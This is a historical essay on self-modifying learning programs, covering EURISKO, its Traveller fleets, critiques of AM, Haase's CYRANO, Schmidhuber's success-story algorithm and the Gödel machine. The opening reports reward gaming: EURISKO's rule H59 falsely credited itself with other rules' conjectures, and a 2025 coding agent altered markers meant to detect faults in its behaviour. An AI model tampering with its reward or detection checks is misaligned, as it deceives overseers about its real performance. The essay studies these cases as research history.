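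More importantly, H59 falsified the evidence its score depended on, whereas that routine exploits a gap in an accurate test. Trying the routine on fresh titles exposes it, but every valuable conjecture that EURISKO added would only have made H59 look better. A person found the fault after deciding that a score of 999 was remarkable enough to investigate. A rule that took credit for only some of the conjectures, and whose score settled at 700, might have escaped notice for much longer. Later theorists have studied when an agent that plans ahead would choose to tamper with its own reward, and in 2025 one of the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine altered markers meant to detect a fault in its behaviour.

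### How the story has changed

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, retold the episode a year after Lenat's paper. In Johnson's version, which doesn't give the rule's number, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. Lenat writes of conjectures, not concepts, and has H59 credited as "one of the discoverers", which leaves the real discoverer's name in place. A rule that overwrote MyCreator would have erased that name. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so the differences may come from Lenat himself or from simplification for a general audience.

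Johnson also states that the rule performed no useful function, which Lenat only implies, and concludes that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat". The qualifier "in effect" is important because neither account describes H59 itself learning anything. EURISKO learned only in the sense that it kept what scored well.

The EURISKO entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, compares some of the program's heuristics to viruses and says that one named itself as the creator of other useful *heuristics*, which would cause EURISKO to use it more often. Lenat mentions neither detail, although more frequent use is a plausible result of a high Worth. The virus comparison is loose, because H59 copied only its name, while a virus gets its host to copy the whole virus. The entry also places the episode in EURISKO's preparation for a tournament of the space-battle game, but Lenat tells it in a passage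 about heuristics for discovering heuristics and doesn't connect it with the game.

The story of the self-deleting rule has been embellished more in retelling. Richard Forsyth's chapter *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* (1984), which Ralph Kenyon quotes on his website, adds the motive that EURISKO had noticed human rules tended to be better than its own. Lenat mentions only an ill-advised experiment. Forsyth also says this was the first machine-made rule EURISKO erased, whereas Lenat says it was "one of the first". Forsyth's version is funnier, but it excludes the possibility that EURISKO lost some good heuristics before it deleted the bad one.

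Forsyth credits the program with "a rudimentary self-consciousness" because it monitored its own performance and recorded its findings as rules about itself. It did both, but the deletion needed only a rule with a broad condition and a unit that met it.

### What the records can settle

Lenat gives H59 a single paragraph, and the self-deleting rule a shorter one. He prints no code for either, and doesn't say when they appeared, how many conjectures H59 added its name to, or how much each one raised its Worth. In May 1983, shortly after hearing Lenat give a talk on EURISKO, Derek Sleeman wrote to ask him how the program assigned credit and blame, which Sleeman called "clearly critical" for the system. Lenat's file contains the question but no reply.

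For forty years nobody else could check, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In late 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for old file names and found Lenat's directories in a public archive of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer soon had EURISKO running again with almost no changes, and anyone can now start a copy with a few commands.

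Neither White_Flame's account nor the instructions for the working copy mentions H59. The rule may be hard to find even if it survives. EURISKO wrote it during a run, so it would be in the program's files only if somebody saved the results of that run or added the rule by hand. Its name may not help much either, because in March 1981 the program was giving its new variants of H1 names such as H1-1 and H1-2. A more promising approach would be to run the recovered program long enough to see whether another rule starts listing itself as the creator of conjectures it didn't make.

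## What EURISKO achieved, and the dispute about it

EURISKO's best-known success, unlike H59, was public. In July 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game based on the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller, with a fleet of spaceships that he and the program had designed. Nobody connected with EURISKO had played the game or seen it played. The fleet won, and Lenat won the 1982 tournament with a very different one.

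### A fleet of 96 ships

Each player had a trillion credits to spend on ships, under about 200 pages of rules. The battles left little room for tactics, so the better-designed fleet usually won. Designing a single ship involved about 50 choices with around ten options each, which allows some 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets. The game's designers had built a mathematical model that convinced them the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships.

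Lenat described the game to EURISKO by typing in 146 units for weapons, armour, kinds of damage and so on. He also wrote three heuristics for managing simulated battles, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun.

EURISKO made random changes to this fleet, discarded the illegal results, and ran battles between the rest and earlier fleets. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes of computer time. Afterwards the program compared the two fleets and wrote several candidate rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. If the winner had both thicker armour and more ships, for example, "add armour" and "add ships" would each explain the result. EURISKO checked the candidates against recorded battles. If both passed, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the other, and tested those in battle too. The rules that survived limited the changes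 it tried next. This was self-modification, because the program was rewriting the rules that guided its own search.

The fleets gradually came to have more ships, which were smaller and more heavily armoured, and large numbers of small missile launchers replaced the huge guns. EURISKO also arrived at the more general rule that the right choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Its final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed, and its main type of ship was slightly more agile than the minimum.

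Most of the other players brought about 20 big ships, as the designers had expected. Lenat describes the usual course of a battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships left | EURISKO's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

A fifth exchange of fire defeated the opponent. A huge gun could destroy a ship with each shot, but EURISKO's fleet had many ships. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before anyone had fired, and the later ones resigned within two exchanges.

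Several of the fleet's features exploited oddities in the rules. Most ships carried a single laser among their 50 or so weapons, purely to absorb damage, because of the way the rules distributed hits. Under another rule, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

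EURISKO found its oddest ship by accident. In one simulation, a losing fleet included a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it, and the battle could not end. EURISKO made a rule of including one such ship. It then looked for something that could destroy such a ship, and found a slow, unarmoured vessel with a large computer and one easily aimed weapon. Neither ship had to fight. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered after Lenat said that if the battle went badly, he would leave only the unhittable ship in the line, withdraw and repair the others, and start again, as often as necessary.

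The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairing damaged ships. Most of EURISKO's specific designs were now useless, but its heuristic about near-extremes still applied and quickly led the program to a ship with almost no defence. Most of the new fleet was fast and had no armour. The last opponent again resigned without firing.

By the time Lenat wrote his paper later that year, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of machine time on the game. He let it run overnight on one or more computers, and each morning he deleted the heuristics he thought wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. If each run took twelve hours, Lenat checked the results of roughly a hundred runs. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, EURISKO came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the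 importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

### What other records support

The story of the tournament may have been embellished over four decades of retelling. In Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist wonders whether he has even the basics right and thinks the tournament is becoming folklore. Nick's *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes Eric Drexler's retelling, in which the other players laugh at the fleet and then lose to it in every round. Drexler's account is accurate but omits how many of them lost by resigning.

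The 1981 win itself is well supported. Lenat cites a report on the contest by Loren Wiseman in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index* identifies Wiseman as the magazine's editor and a co-founder of Game Designers' Workshop, the company that ran the tournament, so the report came from the organisers. The abstract of another paper by Lenat, which a player quotes in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, places EURISKO's design work in June 1981. This fits the 4 June date on one of the units Lenat typed in.

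The fleet list also survives. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355, lists 96 ships, ten of them carried inside others at the start. Of the 96, 75 are of a single type, the Eurisko class. At the listed price, those 75 cost about 977 billion credits, nearly the whole budget. The win therefore depended mostly on one design, and the strange little ships in the best stories were a small part of the cost. Each Eurisko-class ship is listed with a crew of 131, so the trick with a crew of 101 must belong to another design.

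A draft of new tournament rules in Lenat's own files, dated February 1982, makes EURISKO look less exceptional. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) referred to more than one tournament in the first year and said that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won them. Rocks are heavily armoured ships built inside asteroids, as the Eurisko class was. Housman also mentioned games that had run for more than 400 turns without a result, and wanted changes to improve balance. So the organisers had other reasons to revise the rules besides stopping Lenat, though he reports that his win had annoyed them.

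Players still disagree about the purpose of the 75 ships. In a discussion that includes Spinward Flow, one player thinks they were there mainly to absorb enemy fire, while another thinks they were also the main source of firepower, which is closer to Lenat's description. Pete, who began the thread *Eurisko and TCS*, found that accounts differed on whether special tournament rules applied. He guessed that they did in 1982 but not in 1981, and asked whether anyone had the list of the 1982 fleet. The evidence for the second win is much weaker than for the first.

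None of these records can confirm Lenat's 60/40 split, because the organisers saw only the finished fleet. But his own paper gives some relevant evidence, since the runner-up in 1981 also had heavily armoured, slow ships with few large weapons. As far as Lenat reports, that player had no program to help him, yet he had moved a long way from the 20 giants toward EURISKO's solution.

### Mathematics and circuits

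In mathematics, EURISKO had no measure of success as clear as winning at Traveller, and the program rated most of its own results. It started with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory, and in about 500 hours it considered another thousand. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and Lenat says that human inspection later confirmed this. Those 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

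EURISKO derived one of the heuristics from its work on multiplication. Multiplying numbers is quick, but the program had taken a very long time to do the reverse, finding every way to factorise a number. The resulting heuristic was to look first for a fast way to compute any inverse function that is needed even once.

EURISKO spent about half its time on results of the kind AM had already found, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter on trying to make new heuristics and slots. That last quarter, about 125 hours, produced 11 heuristics and 7 slots. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked when it got stuck. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left little to find, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. By this measure, EURISKO had not solved the problem it was built for, at least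 in mathematics, where the problem arose.

In circuit design, Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, on chips with several layers of components. EURISKO first combined basic materials and electric fields, and quickly reinvented standard parts such as the transistor. Lenat explains that these parts were short expressions in the language he had given it. Gibbons thought this level too low, so the team moved to a higher one. There, heuristics about symmetry almost immediately produced a new device that computed two logical functions at once. Lenat does not say that EURISKO had written those heuristics, but it wrote a few other useful rules, such as running the wires north to south in every second metal layer and east to west in the others. The work took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, and about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

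### Ritchie and Hanna's objection

The main published attack was on AM, but it also applied to everything Lenat had built on AM's success. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, objected that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques remained obscure. They saw this as a fault of the whole field. A researcher writes a large program, prints some striking output, and publishes a theory of how the program works. The program then seems to prove the theory, but they pointed out that the two may not match in detail and that the author may play down or conceal the mismatch.

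They went through Lenat's thesis looking for such mismatches. The thesis lists 243 separate heuristics, and they questioned how these corresponded to the code. Lenat thought they had misunderstood him, but acknowledged that he had often coded several heuristics as one block, so that by another count AM had about 150 rules, some of them very large. They asked where AM kept the rules that suggested new tasks, and Lenat replied that he had kept them in one long list, whose location changed from month to month. They also asked how a rule could have a condition beginning "after trying to". Lenat answered that AM ran the rules for each task twice and kept a detailed trace of what had happened.

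Most of this is ordinary untidiness in a research program. But Ritchie and Hanna also identified several obscure passages about how AM constructed new code, and Lenat agreed that this process was central to why the program worked. He said that a fundamental source of AM's power was writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. The thesis therefore gave readers a long list of mathematical heuristics but a poor description of something at least as important. Lenat wished Ritchie and Hanna had chosen somebody else's program, but he strongly agreed with the general lesson they drew.

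The published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, came directly after the criticism in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, answered mainly that AM succeeded because Lisp and mathematics fit each other closely. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in a concept that a program discovers. That is a fair question about AM, since its records became "numbers" when Lenat gave them that name.

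The reply explains AM persuasively, but only after the fact. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. An experimenter could have removed groups of heuristics one at a time, or given AM a language less suited to mathematics, and counted the useful concepts it still produced. Lenat instead built another, more complicated program, and its results raised the same doubts.

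### Haase's reconstruction

Kenneth Haase, a graduate student at MIT, came closest to an independent check. He studied Lenat's papers, spent some hours using EURISKO at Xerox, and wrote a program called CYRANO. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) reports that an early version of CYRANO, with most of EURISKO's control structure, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. This is decent evidence that Lenat's methods worked roughly as described, but it doesn't test the fleets or the self-written heuristics.

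Haase accepted Lenat and Brown's explanation but thought it incomplete. Multiplication was only one small edit away from AM's starting definitions, and the concept of divisors was five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. AM was interesting because it turned its findings into new concepts and then searched among combinations of those. Such a program keeps changing the space it is searching. Haase argued that, to keep going, it has to produce concepts that its own methods can work on again.

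He showed how AM failed to do this at its most famous step. AM had already derived its "same size" test from equality. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It found one, which replaced every element with the symbol T:

```
(A B C)   becomes   (T T T)
(X Y Z)   becomes   (T T T)
(P Q)     becomes   (T T)
```

Lists of Ts behave like numbers, such as 3 or 2, and Lenat named them "Numbers". All of AM's arithmetic came from them. But *Discovery Systems*, a second paper by Haase (1987), explained that CANONIZE recognised only a few ways in which lists can differ, such as the order or number of their elements. A list of identical Ts has no structure of that kind left to remove, so AM used the heuristic successfully once and never again.

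CYRANO's version was meant to avoid this by creating a proper class for each size, such as "all lists with five elements", and treating the classes as objects it could group again. From the numbers it might then go on to fractions or arithmetic with remainders. Haase wrote that he expected to see this once CYRANO had made enough progress. In March 1987 the program was still unfinished, and he had only speculative ideas for choosing among the many new concepts it could form. He completed a doctorate on the subject three years later with *Invention and exploration in discovery*.

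Lenat had tried to remedy AM's decline by letting heuristics repair one another as the concepts changed. Haase judged that this had largely failed to keep the program's concepts usable. In his reading, EURISKO ended up relying on general principles for forming concepts across many fields, which a designer could build in from the start. He still wanted CYRANO to modify its own heuristics, because the best way to choose among possible concepts varies from field to field. In his scheme, a good fixed design keeps discovery going, and self-modification makes it more efficient.

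In 1983 Lenat was looking forward to the next Traveller tournament, but White_Flame describes him as retiring from the contest "semi-voluntarily". He then began Cyc, a very large collection of everyday knowledge in a form that programs can use. According to the Alignment Forum entry on EURISKO, Cyc was originally meant to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. Yet Lenat had credited EURISKO's lack of common sense for some of its success at Traveller, since it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. That ignorance helps in finding loopholes in an artificial set of rules, but it helps much less in judging whether a new mathematical idea is worthwhile.

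### What the recovered code can confirm

White_Flame found Lenat's directories on 24 November 2023 using file names from Lenat's thesis, in which Lenat jokingly told readers who wanted to "steal AM" exactly which files to take. AM has its own area in the archive. The EURISKO and Traveller files are mixed together in a less orderly collection, and the code is dense and often has no comments. White_Flame thought the code might be complete, and a rough catalogue followed in January 2024.

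The working copy runs in Medley, a revival of Lenat's Lisp system. It shows that the program existed, contrary to a suspicion his secrecy had encouraged, and that enough of it survives to load and start. But the instructions explain only how to load and start it. Neither they nor White_Flame's account includes any new heuristics, mathematical results or fleet.

Even a long rerun would not repeat the original work exactly, because EURISKO made some of its changes at random and Lenat intervened every morning. His decisions determined which heuristics the program had available the next night, and nobody can reproduce those decisions unless he wrote them down. If a rerun failed, the reason might be that EURISKO was weaker than Lenat believed, or that the rerun lacked his interventions.

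### How much self-modification contributed

Lenat does not report repeating the fleet search with the same simulator and starting fleet but without letting EURISKO write rules, so his results don't measure how much the self-written rules helped. The closest comparison is an experiment in which EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals. When mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. The program then learned rules about which changes go together, such as that an animal should become better at noticing predators if it becomes worse at fighting. When rules like this guided the mutations, the animals improved quickly. Lenat gives no figures, but the result suggests that a program can speed up a search by writing rules for it.

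Something similar probably happened with the fleets. The rule about near-extremes is the best evidence, because EURISKO wrote it under one set of tournament rules and used it under another. Most of the other design rules, such as adding ships or armour, recorded the kinds of changes that were already winning simulated battles. A simpler program that kept whatever changes won might have arrived at similar designs more slowly. The runner-up's fleet also suggests that a patient person with the rulebook could have found the basic design.

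Lenat's contribution is harder to separate out. The heuristics he deleted and rewarded each morning faced a second acceptance test, his own judgment, in addition to the simulated battles. The battles could show that a fleet won, but a bad heuristic could waste many nights before its record showed that it was bad, and one like H59 could have a perfect record. EURISKO got its best results by modifying itself while a person controlled quality, and no one knows how far it would have got without Lenat.

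The case for deeper self-modification, where heuristics improve the heuristics that write heuristics, is weaker still. H12′ and the rules that followed from it show that EURISKO could learn from such changes. But Lenat does not trace any feature of the winning fleets or the new circuits to a rule that the program had improved in this way. The fleets came mainly from a fast simulator, many trials and Lenat's supervision, and the rules that EURISKO wrote for itself probably shortened the search.

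## Self-modifying policies that undo changes which do not pay

EURISKO relied on Lenat to delete its bad heuristics each morning. Schmidhuber set out to build a learner that needed no such person, taking some ideas from EURISKO and Haase's CYRANO. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), he argued that a learner should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. In meta-evolution, his name for breeding better methods of breeding programs, the programs at each level modify those on the level below and are scored by how well those perform. He also tried out a small language that could refer to and extend itself, but conceded in the abstract that the results could not show concrete cases of self-reference and that the available computers were much too weak. He later found the stack of levels unnatural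 and wanted to merge them into one. In 1987 he had no convincing way to decide which changes deserved credit for an improvement.

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes an agent whose instructions include some that alter its policy, the probabilistic rule by which it chooses its next instruction. At first the agent makes changes more or less at random, and a small fixed program undoes those that have not been followed by faster reward.

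### The success-story criterion

The agent runs once and is never reset between attempts. Its environment occasionally gives it a numerical reward. Time keeps running while the agent computes or tests a change, so that time counts against the change.

Before the agent changes any part of its policy, the fixed program saves the old values on a stack, where the last item stored is the first removed. It also marks the stack with checkpoints, each recording the time and the total reward so far. The changes made between consecutive checkpoints form a batch.

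Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, give the acceptance test as a chain of inequalities. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the times of the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. Then the test requires:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)]/(t − t_V)

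Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time from a checkpoint up to now. The average since each checkpoint must exceed the average since every earlier one, and the average since the first must exceed the average over the agent's whole life. If the newest checkpoint fails this test, the program restores the values saved since then, discards the checkpoint, and tests the previous one. Once the condition holds or no checkpoints are left, the program sets a new checkpoint and the agent continues.

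Here is an invented run with an evaluation every 1,000 steps:

| Step | Total reward | Average since start | Since A (step 1,000) | Since B (step 2,000) | Since C (step 3,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 | | | | Set A |
| 2,000 | 250 | 0.125 | 0.150 | | | Keep A, set B |
| 3,000 | 450 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.200 | | Keep A and B, set C |
| 4,000 | 580 | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.165 | 0.130 | Undo batch C |

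At step 4,000 the average since C is 0.130, which is lower than the 0.165 since B, so the program restores the policy as it stood at step 3,000. The average since B is higher than the 0.160 since A, so the program keeps batch B, and it also keeps batch A.

The program only narrowly keeps batch B. If the agent had earned 100 points in the last 1,000 steps instead of 130, the averages since A and since B would both be 0.150. A tie counts as a failure, so the program would have undone B too, even though B had seemed to help until batch C.

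Because early changes affect later ones, the algorithm evaluates each batch of changes by all the results that follow it, good and bad.

In simpler terms, a checkpoint passes if the agent has earned faster since it was set than in the interval between the previous checkpoint and it. Batch C failed because the agent's rate since C, 0.130, was lower than its rate between B and C, 0.200. Earlier links held when the later checkpoints were set, so the program only needs to examine the newest surviving pair at each stage.

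### A policy that changes its own odds

Almost any learning method can supply the changes to the policy. *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber's later paper on proof-based self-modification, calls a policy self-modifying when it includes the learning method's own adjustable parts.

In the 1997 version, the policy consists of 50 cells, each with its own probabilities for the numbers 0 to 6. The agent draws a number from one cell to select an instruction, draws the instruction's inputs from the cells that follow, runs it, and moves on. Four of the instructions do arithmetic or copy values, and a fifth jumps back to the first cell.

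The sixth, IncProb, raises one probability in a cell by 15 per cent, then rescales all the probabilities in that cell so that they still sum to 1. For example, a 0.20 chance of producing "multiply" rises to 0.23, then falls to about 0.223 after rescaling. No probability can fall below 0.001.

IncProb has its own number, so its probabilities are in the table with all the others. The policy can make self-modification rarer or more frequent, or direct it at particular cells. The same instruction adjusts the probabilities of both arithmetic and self-modification, so there is no separate level for learning to learn.

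The seventh instruction, EndSelfMod, ends a series of changes and switches IncProb off until more rewards arrive. Two changes that are each harmful alone may be useful together, so the agent needs to be able to complete both before the test.

### Evidence that undoing helps

The clearest test of the undo mechanism used a learner that did not modify its own learning rule. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering gave it a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals of increasing difficulty. It used Levin search, which tries likely and fast programs first, to build short programs from instructions such as "go forward until blocked, then turn left". Whenever a program reached a goal, a fixed rule made its instructions more probable. The learner had to find the first four goals in each of ten rounds, then the first five, and so on up to seven.

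When the learner carried its experience through all 40 rounds, it needed about 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it. At the end, 996 changes to its probabilities remained without the algorithm, but only 63 with it. Schmidhuber and colleagues had first chosen the best learning rate for each version. The version that could undo changes solved every task at all the rates they tried, while the other succeeded only at small rates.

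In one case, undoing earlier changes helped the learner reach the sixth goal sooner. The simplest program for the fifth goal ended with "go forward until blocked, then turn right", and success made that ending very probable. The sixth goal needed a jump instruction there instead. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm reversed some of the changes, which made jumps more likely.

### Evidence from policies that modify themselves

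The self-modifying policy faced a different task in the same paper. It had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. It received a reward of 1 for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct one and nothing otherwise. The harder functions gradually replaced the easier ones as its performance improved. After about 100 million trials, its most probable program was:

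```
z - y                 (store the result)
x - result            (gives x + y - z)
result * result       (2nd power)
result * result       (4th power)
result * result       (8th power)
jump to the first cell
```

The policy had modified itself about 500,000 times by then, and only about 200 of the changes were still in force. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start, and less often near the end, when it had little left to learn.

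By the paper's estimate, a random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find the last function, a billion times as many as the agent needed. But the agent worked up to this function, the hardest, through easier ones, and the random search would start with it, so the comparison mixes the benefit of self-modification with the benefit of graded tasks.

Schmidhuber's 1994 report has a fairer comparison, in which the same agent ran for a billion time steps with its self-modifying instructions working and a billion with them switched off. In one task, the agent had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables and earned a point for each correct one. It averaged 1.4 points without self-modification, while with it the average reached 23.7 by the end. In a small maze, the average journey to the goal took 12,637 steps without self-modification and 79.7 with it.

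These results show that the agent learned, but not whether *learning to learn* helped, because the agent couldn't learn with self-modification switched off. Testing that would have required comparing the full agent with one that changed its probabilities at random, at a fixed rate, and undid the failures in the same way. Schmidhuber reports no such run. He does report that at one point in the number-writing task, 5 of the 167 entries on the stack were changes to the probability of a self-modifying instruction in a single cell, and 8 more concerned EndSelfMod. Some of the surviving changes therefore affected how the agent modified itself, though that doesn't establish how much they helped. In 1997, Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to find out how far the system used self-modification to learn how to self-modify.

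Progress came in bursts. In the small maze, the agent's shortest journey stayed at 83 steps for over five million time steps, then fell to 32 within about 2.5 million more. Schmidhuber thought the agent had made a "revolutionary" discovery that made smaller ones possible. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), which re-implemented the algorithm and added a neural network for perception, suggests a more mundane explanation for the stepwise learning of such agents. They had to build any useful processing of their inputs from long sequences of arithmetic instructions, and an incomplete sequence brought little benefit.

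The method also worked when the environment changed because other agents were learning. In one experiment, two agents shared a large space of 600 by 500 pixels, where each had to fetch a key and open a door for the other before either could reach the goal. After 130,000 trials, the average trial length had fallen by a factor of 60. In another experiment, three agents chased one another, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for being caught. Each agent's opponents kept improving, but it still built up a history of successful changes because it lost points more and more slowly.

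### What the agent can find out about itself

The 1994 agent could read its own policy through an instruction called GetP, which copied any of the policy's probabilities into working memory. Its inputs also included the current time, its position in the program and the height of the stack. It could not read the contents of the stack, which recorded what it had changed, when, and how much reward it had at the time. Schmidhuber planned instructions for that but had not yet written them.

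The agent that learned the eighth power had seven instructions, none of which could read the probabilities in its policy, so it changed the policy without being able to inspect it.

Neither agent had any description of what a change would do. In EURISKO, the name of a slot showed what the code in it was for, so the failure of H12′ could lead to rules against similar edits. When the success-story algorithm undoes a batch, it only restores the old numbers, so the agent may make the same change again. The agent could in principle leave itself a note in its working memory, which an undo doesn't clear, but it would first have to learn to write and use such notes.

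The self-model is used mostly by the fixed program that undoes changes. The times, rewards and old values on the stack are enough to reverse past policy changes but not to predict the effect of a new one. The agent doesn't need such predictions because almost every mistake in the policy can be undone.

Undoing a change to the policy may not undo its effects on the world. If a bad change makes a robot drive off a cliff, restoring the policy's old probabilities doesn't reverse the fall. Schmidhuber acknowledged that only the direct effects on the policy can be undone.

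### What the policy cannot reach

Lenat did not explain what his protected level contained, but Schmidhuber described his protected code. The policy cannot alter the inequality, the clock, the reward total, the saved values or the meaning of the instructions, nor can it lower the minimum probability. It can change itself only through IncProb or, in the 1994 version, through a pair of instructions that raise and lower probabilities.

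This blocks the trick that H59 used. The program assigns credit by time alone, so no instruction can claim credit for a batch by writing its name beside a reward it did not earn. A useless batch can still benefit from a good one, though. If the useless batch passes once by chance and the good batch follows, the good batch's rewards raise the average reward since each batch.

The policy can postpone an evaluation by not closing a series of changes or, in the general design, by making EndSelfMod wait for more rewards. It cannot avoid evaluation forever, because the minimum probability ensures that EndSelfMod will eventually be selected. Waiting also takes time, which lowers the average if no reward arrives.

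### Luck and changing environments

The program evaluates each batch of changes by comparing a single stretch of experience with earlier experience. It does not test what would have happened without the batch.

Suppose that batch C in the worked example reduced the agent's reward by a quarter, but that all rewards doubled at step 3,000 for an unrelated reason. The agent would earn 300 points in the next 1,000 steps instead of the 400 it would have earned without C. Its average since C, 0.30, would still exceed the earlier 0.20, so the program would keep a harmful batch. If rewards had halved instead, a batch that raised earnings by half would earn the agent 150 points instead of 100, but the program would undo it because 0.15 is less than 0.20.

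Schmidhuber raised these problems himself. He replied that an agent without complete knowledge of its environment can rely only on experience, and cannot tell whether its reward changed because of the environment or because of something it did long ago. If the task changes, the program undoes old changes in reverse order until those that remain suit both the old task and the new one. When a harmful change survives, it is usually because later, useful changes made up for it, and the agent can always reverse it with another self-modification. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) added that the agent learns to lengthen its evaluations until the reward figures are reliable.

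These replies explain why luck need not ruin the method, but they don't show that the surviving changes are the ones that helped. In the function-learning experiment, the evaluation came after every fifth reward, so the agent had little opportunity to wait for better figures. When an agent makes half a million changes, some will pass any single test by luck.

Repeated testing should remove many of those, since every surviving checkpoint has to keep passing. In the 1994 runs, however, the program rarely undid any but the ten or so most recent sets of changes. Schmidhuber took this as a sign that the older ones were stable. Their tests may also have become nearly impossible to fail, because each later improvement raises the average reward since every earlier checkpoint.

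A designer who can repeat tasks has a better remedy, which is to test edits in a separate run. The robot agents in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) confirm their edits each night with an additional run on 256 tasks. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that when an agent can also widen the range of changes it considers, even separate tests can certify an improvement only while that range stays suitably restricted. A large enough range will contain a change that passes by chance.

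The algorithm fails completely in some environments. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, the program undoes every change, including any that slowed the fall. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged this, and they did not promise the best possible policy or any particular speed of improvement. Schmidhuber's next major design, the Gödel machine, requires a proof to justify a change, instead of a record of past reward.

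### Schmidhuber's claims of priority

In September 2026, when several AI companies were talking about recursive self-improvement, Schmidhuber published a history that describes his 1987 thesis as the first publication of concrete algorithms for it. He had already made the claim in similar words in a set of slides (Schmidhuber, 2017), while *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) presented much the same work as "metalearning".

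The claim is strongest against Good, who had no algorithm, and against the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose 1967 thoughts on "metapolicies" Schmidhuber also mentions. It is weaker against EURISKO, which was running and rewriting its own heuristics several years before the thesis that names it as an inspiration. In 1994 Schmidhuber explained that he did not count earlier systems such as EURISKO because too much of their behaviour was unmodifiable, or because they had no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system. H59 supports the complaint about credit, but by Schmidhuber's own account, his 1987 design for merging the levels had no convincing way to assign credit either.

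Schmidhuber's stronger claim is to the 1994 method, which automatically tested the long-term effects of self-modification. He and his colleagues wrote in 1997 that no previous approach had tried to judge policy changes by their effect on the speed of later reward. The method does not seem to have been widely adopted, since his 2011 summary calls it simple, general and "waiting to be re-discovered".

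## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

The success-story algorithm evaluates a change by the reward that follows it, whereas the Gödel machine must first prove that a change will serve its goal better than carrying on without it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that searches for such proofs about itself alongside its ordinary work. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own unprovability. The fifth version of the paper, from December 2006, sets out the design in detail.

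### Solver and proof searcher

The machine runs once, for T time steps. Its memory is a binary string, *s*, which holds a clock, the latest input from the world, the latest output, and the machine's software, *p*.

At the start, *p* has two parts, which run side by side. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing program, even a poor one, such as an ordinary one that learns from rewards. The proof searcher looks for a program called *switchprog*, which could rewrite the solver, the searcher or all of *p*, and for a proof that running it is worthwhile. Once the searcher has both, the machine runs *switchprog*.

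"Worthwhile" means that the rewrite increases utility. The usual choice of utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment and r is the reward at each step. E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution μ that describes how the world responds to the machine. The designer can choose a different objective, such as reward in the worst case. Ordinary computing problems can also be expressed as rewards. To have the machine settle Goldbach's conjecture, which AM rediscovered, Schmidhuber suggests a reward of 1/*t*, where *t* is the time taken to produce and verify the first proof or disproof.

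### The axioms

A proof needs axioms, statements that the prover accepts without proof. The designer writes them into the initial program, in six groups:

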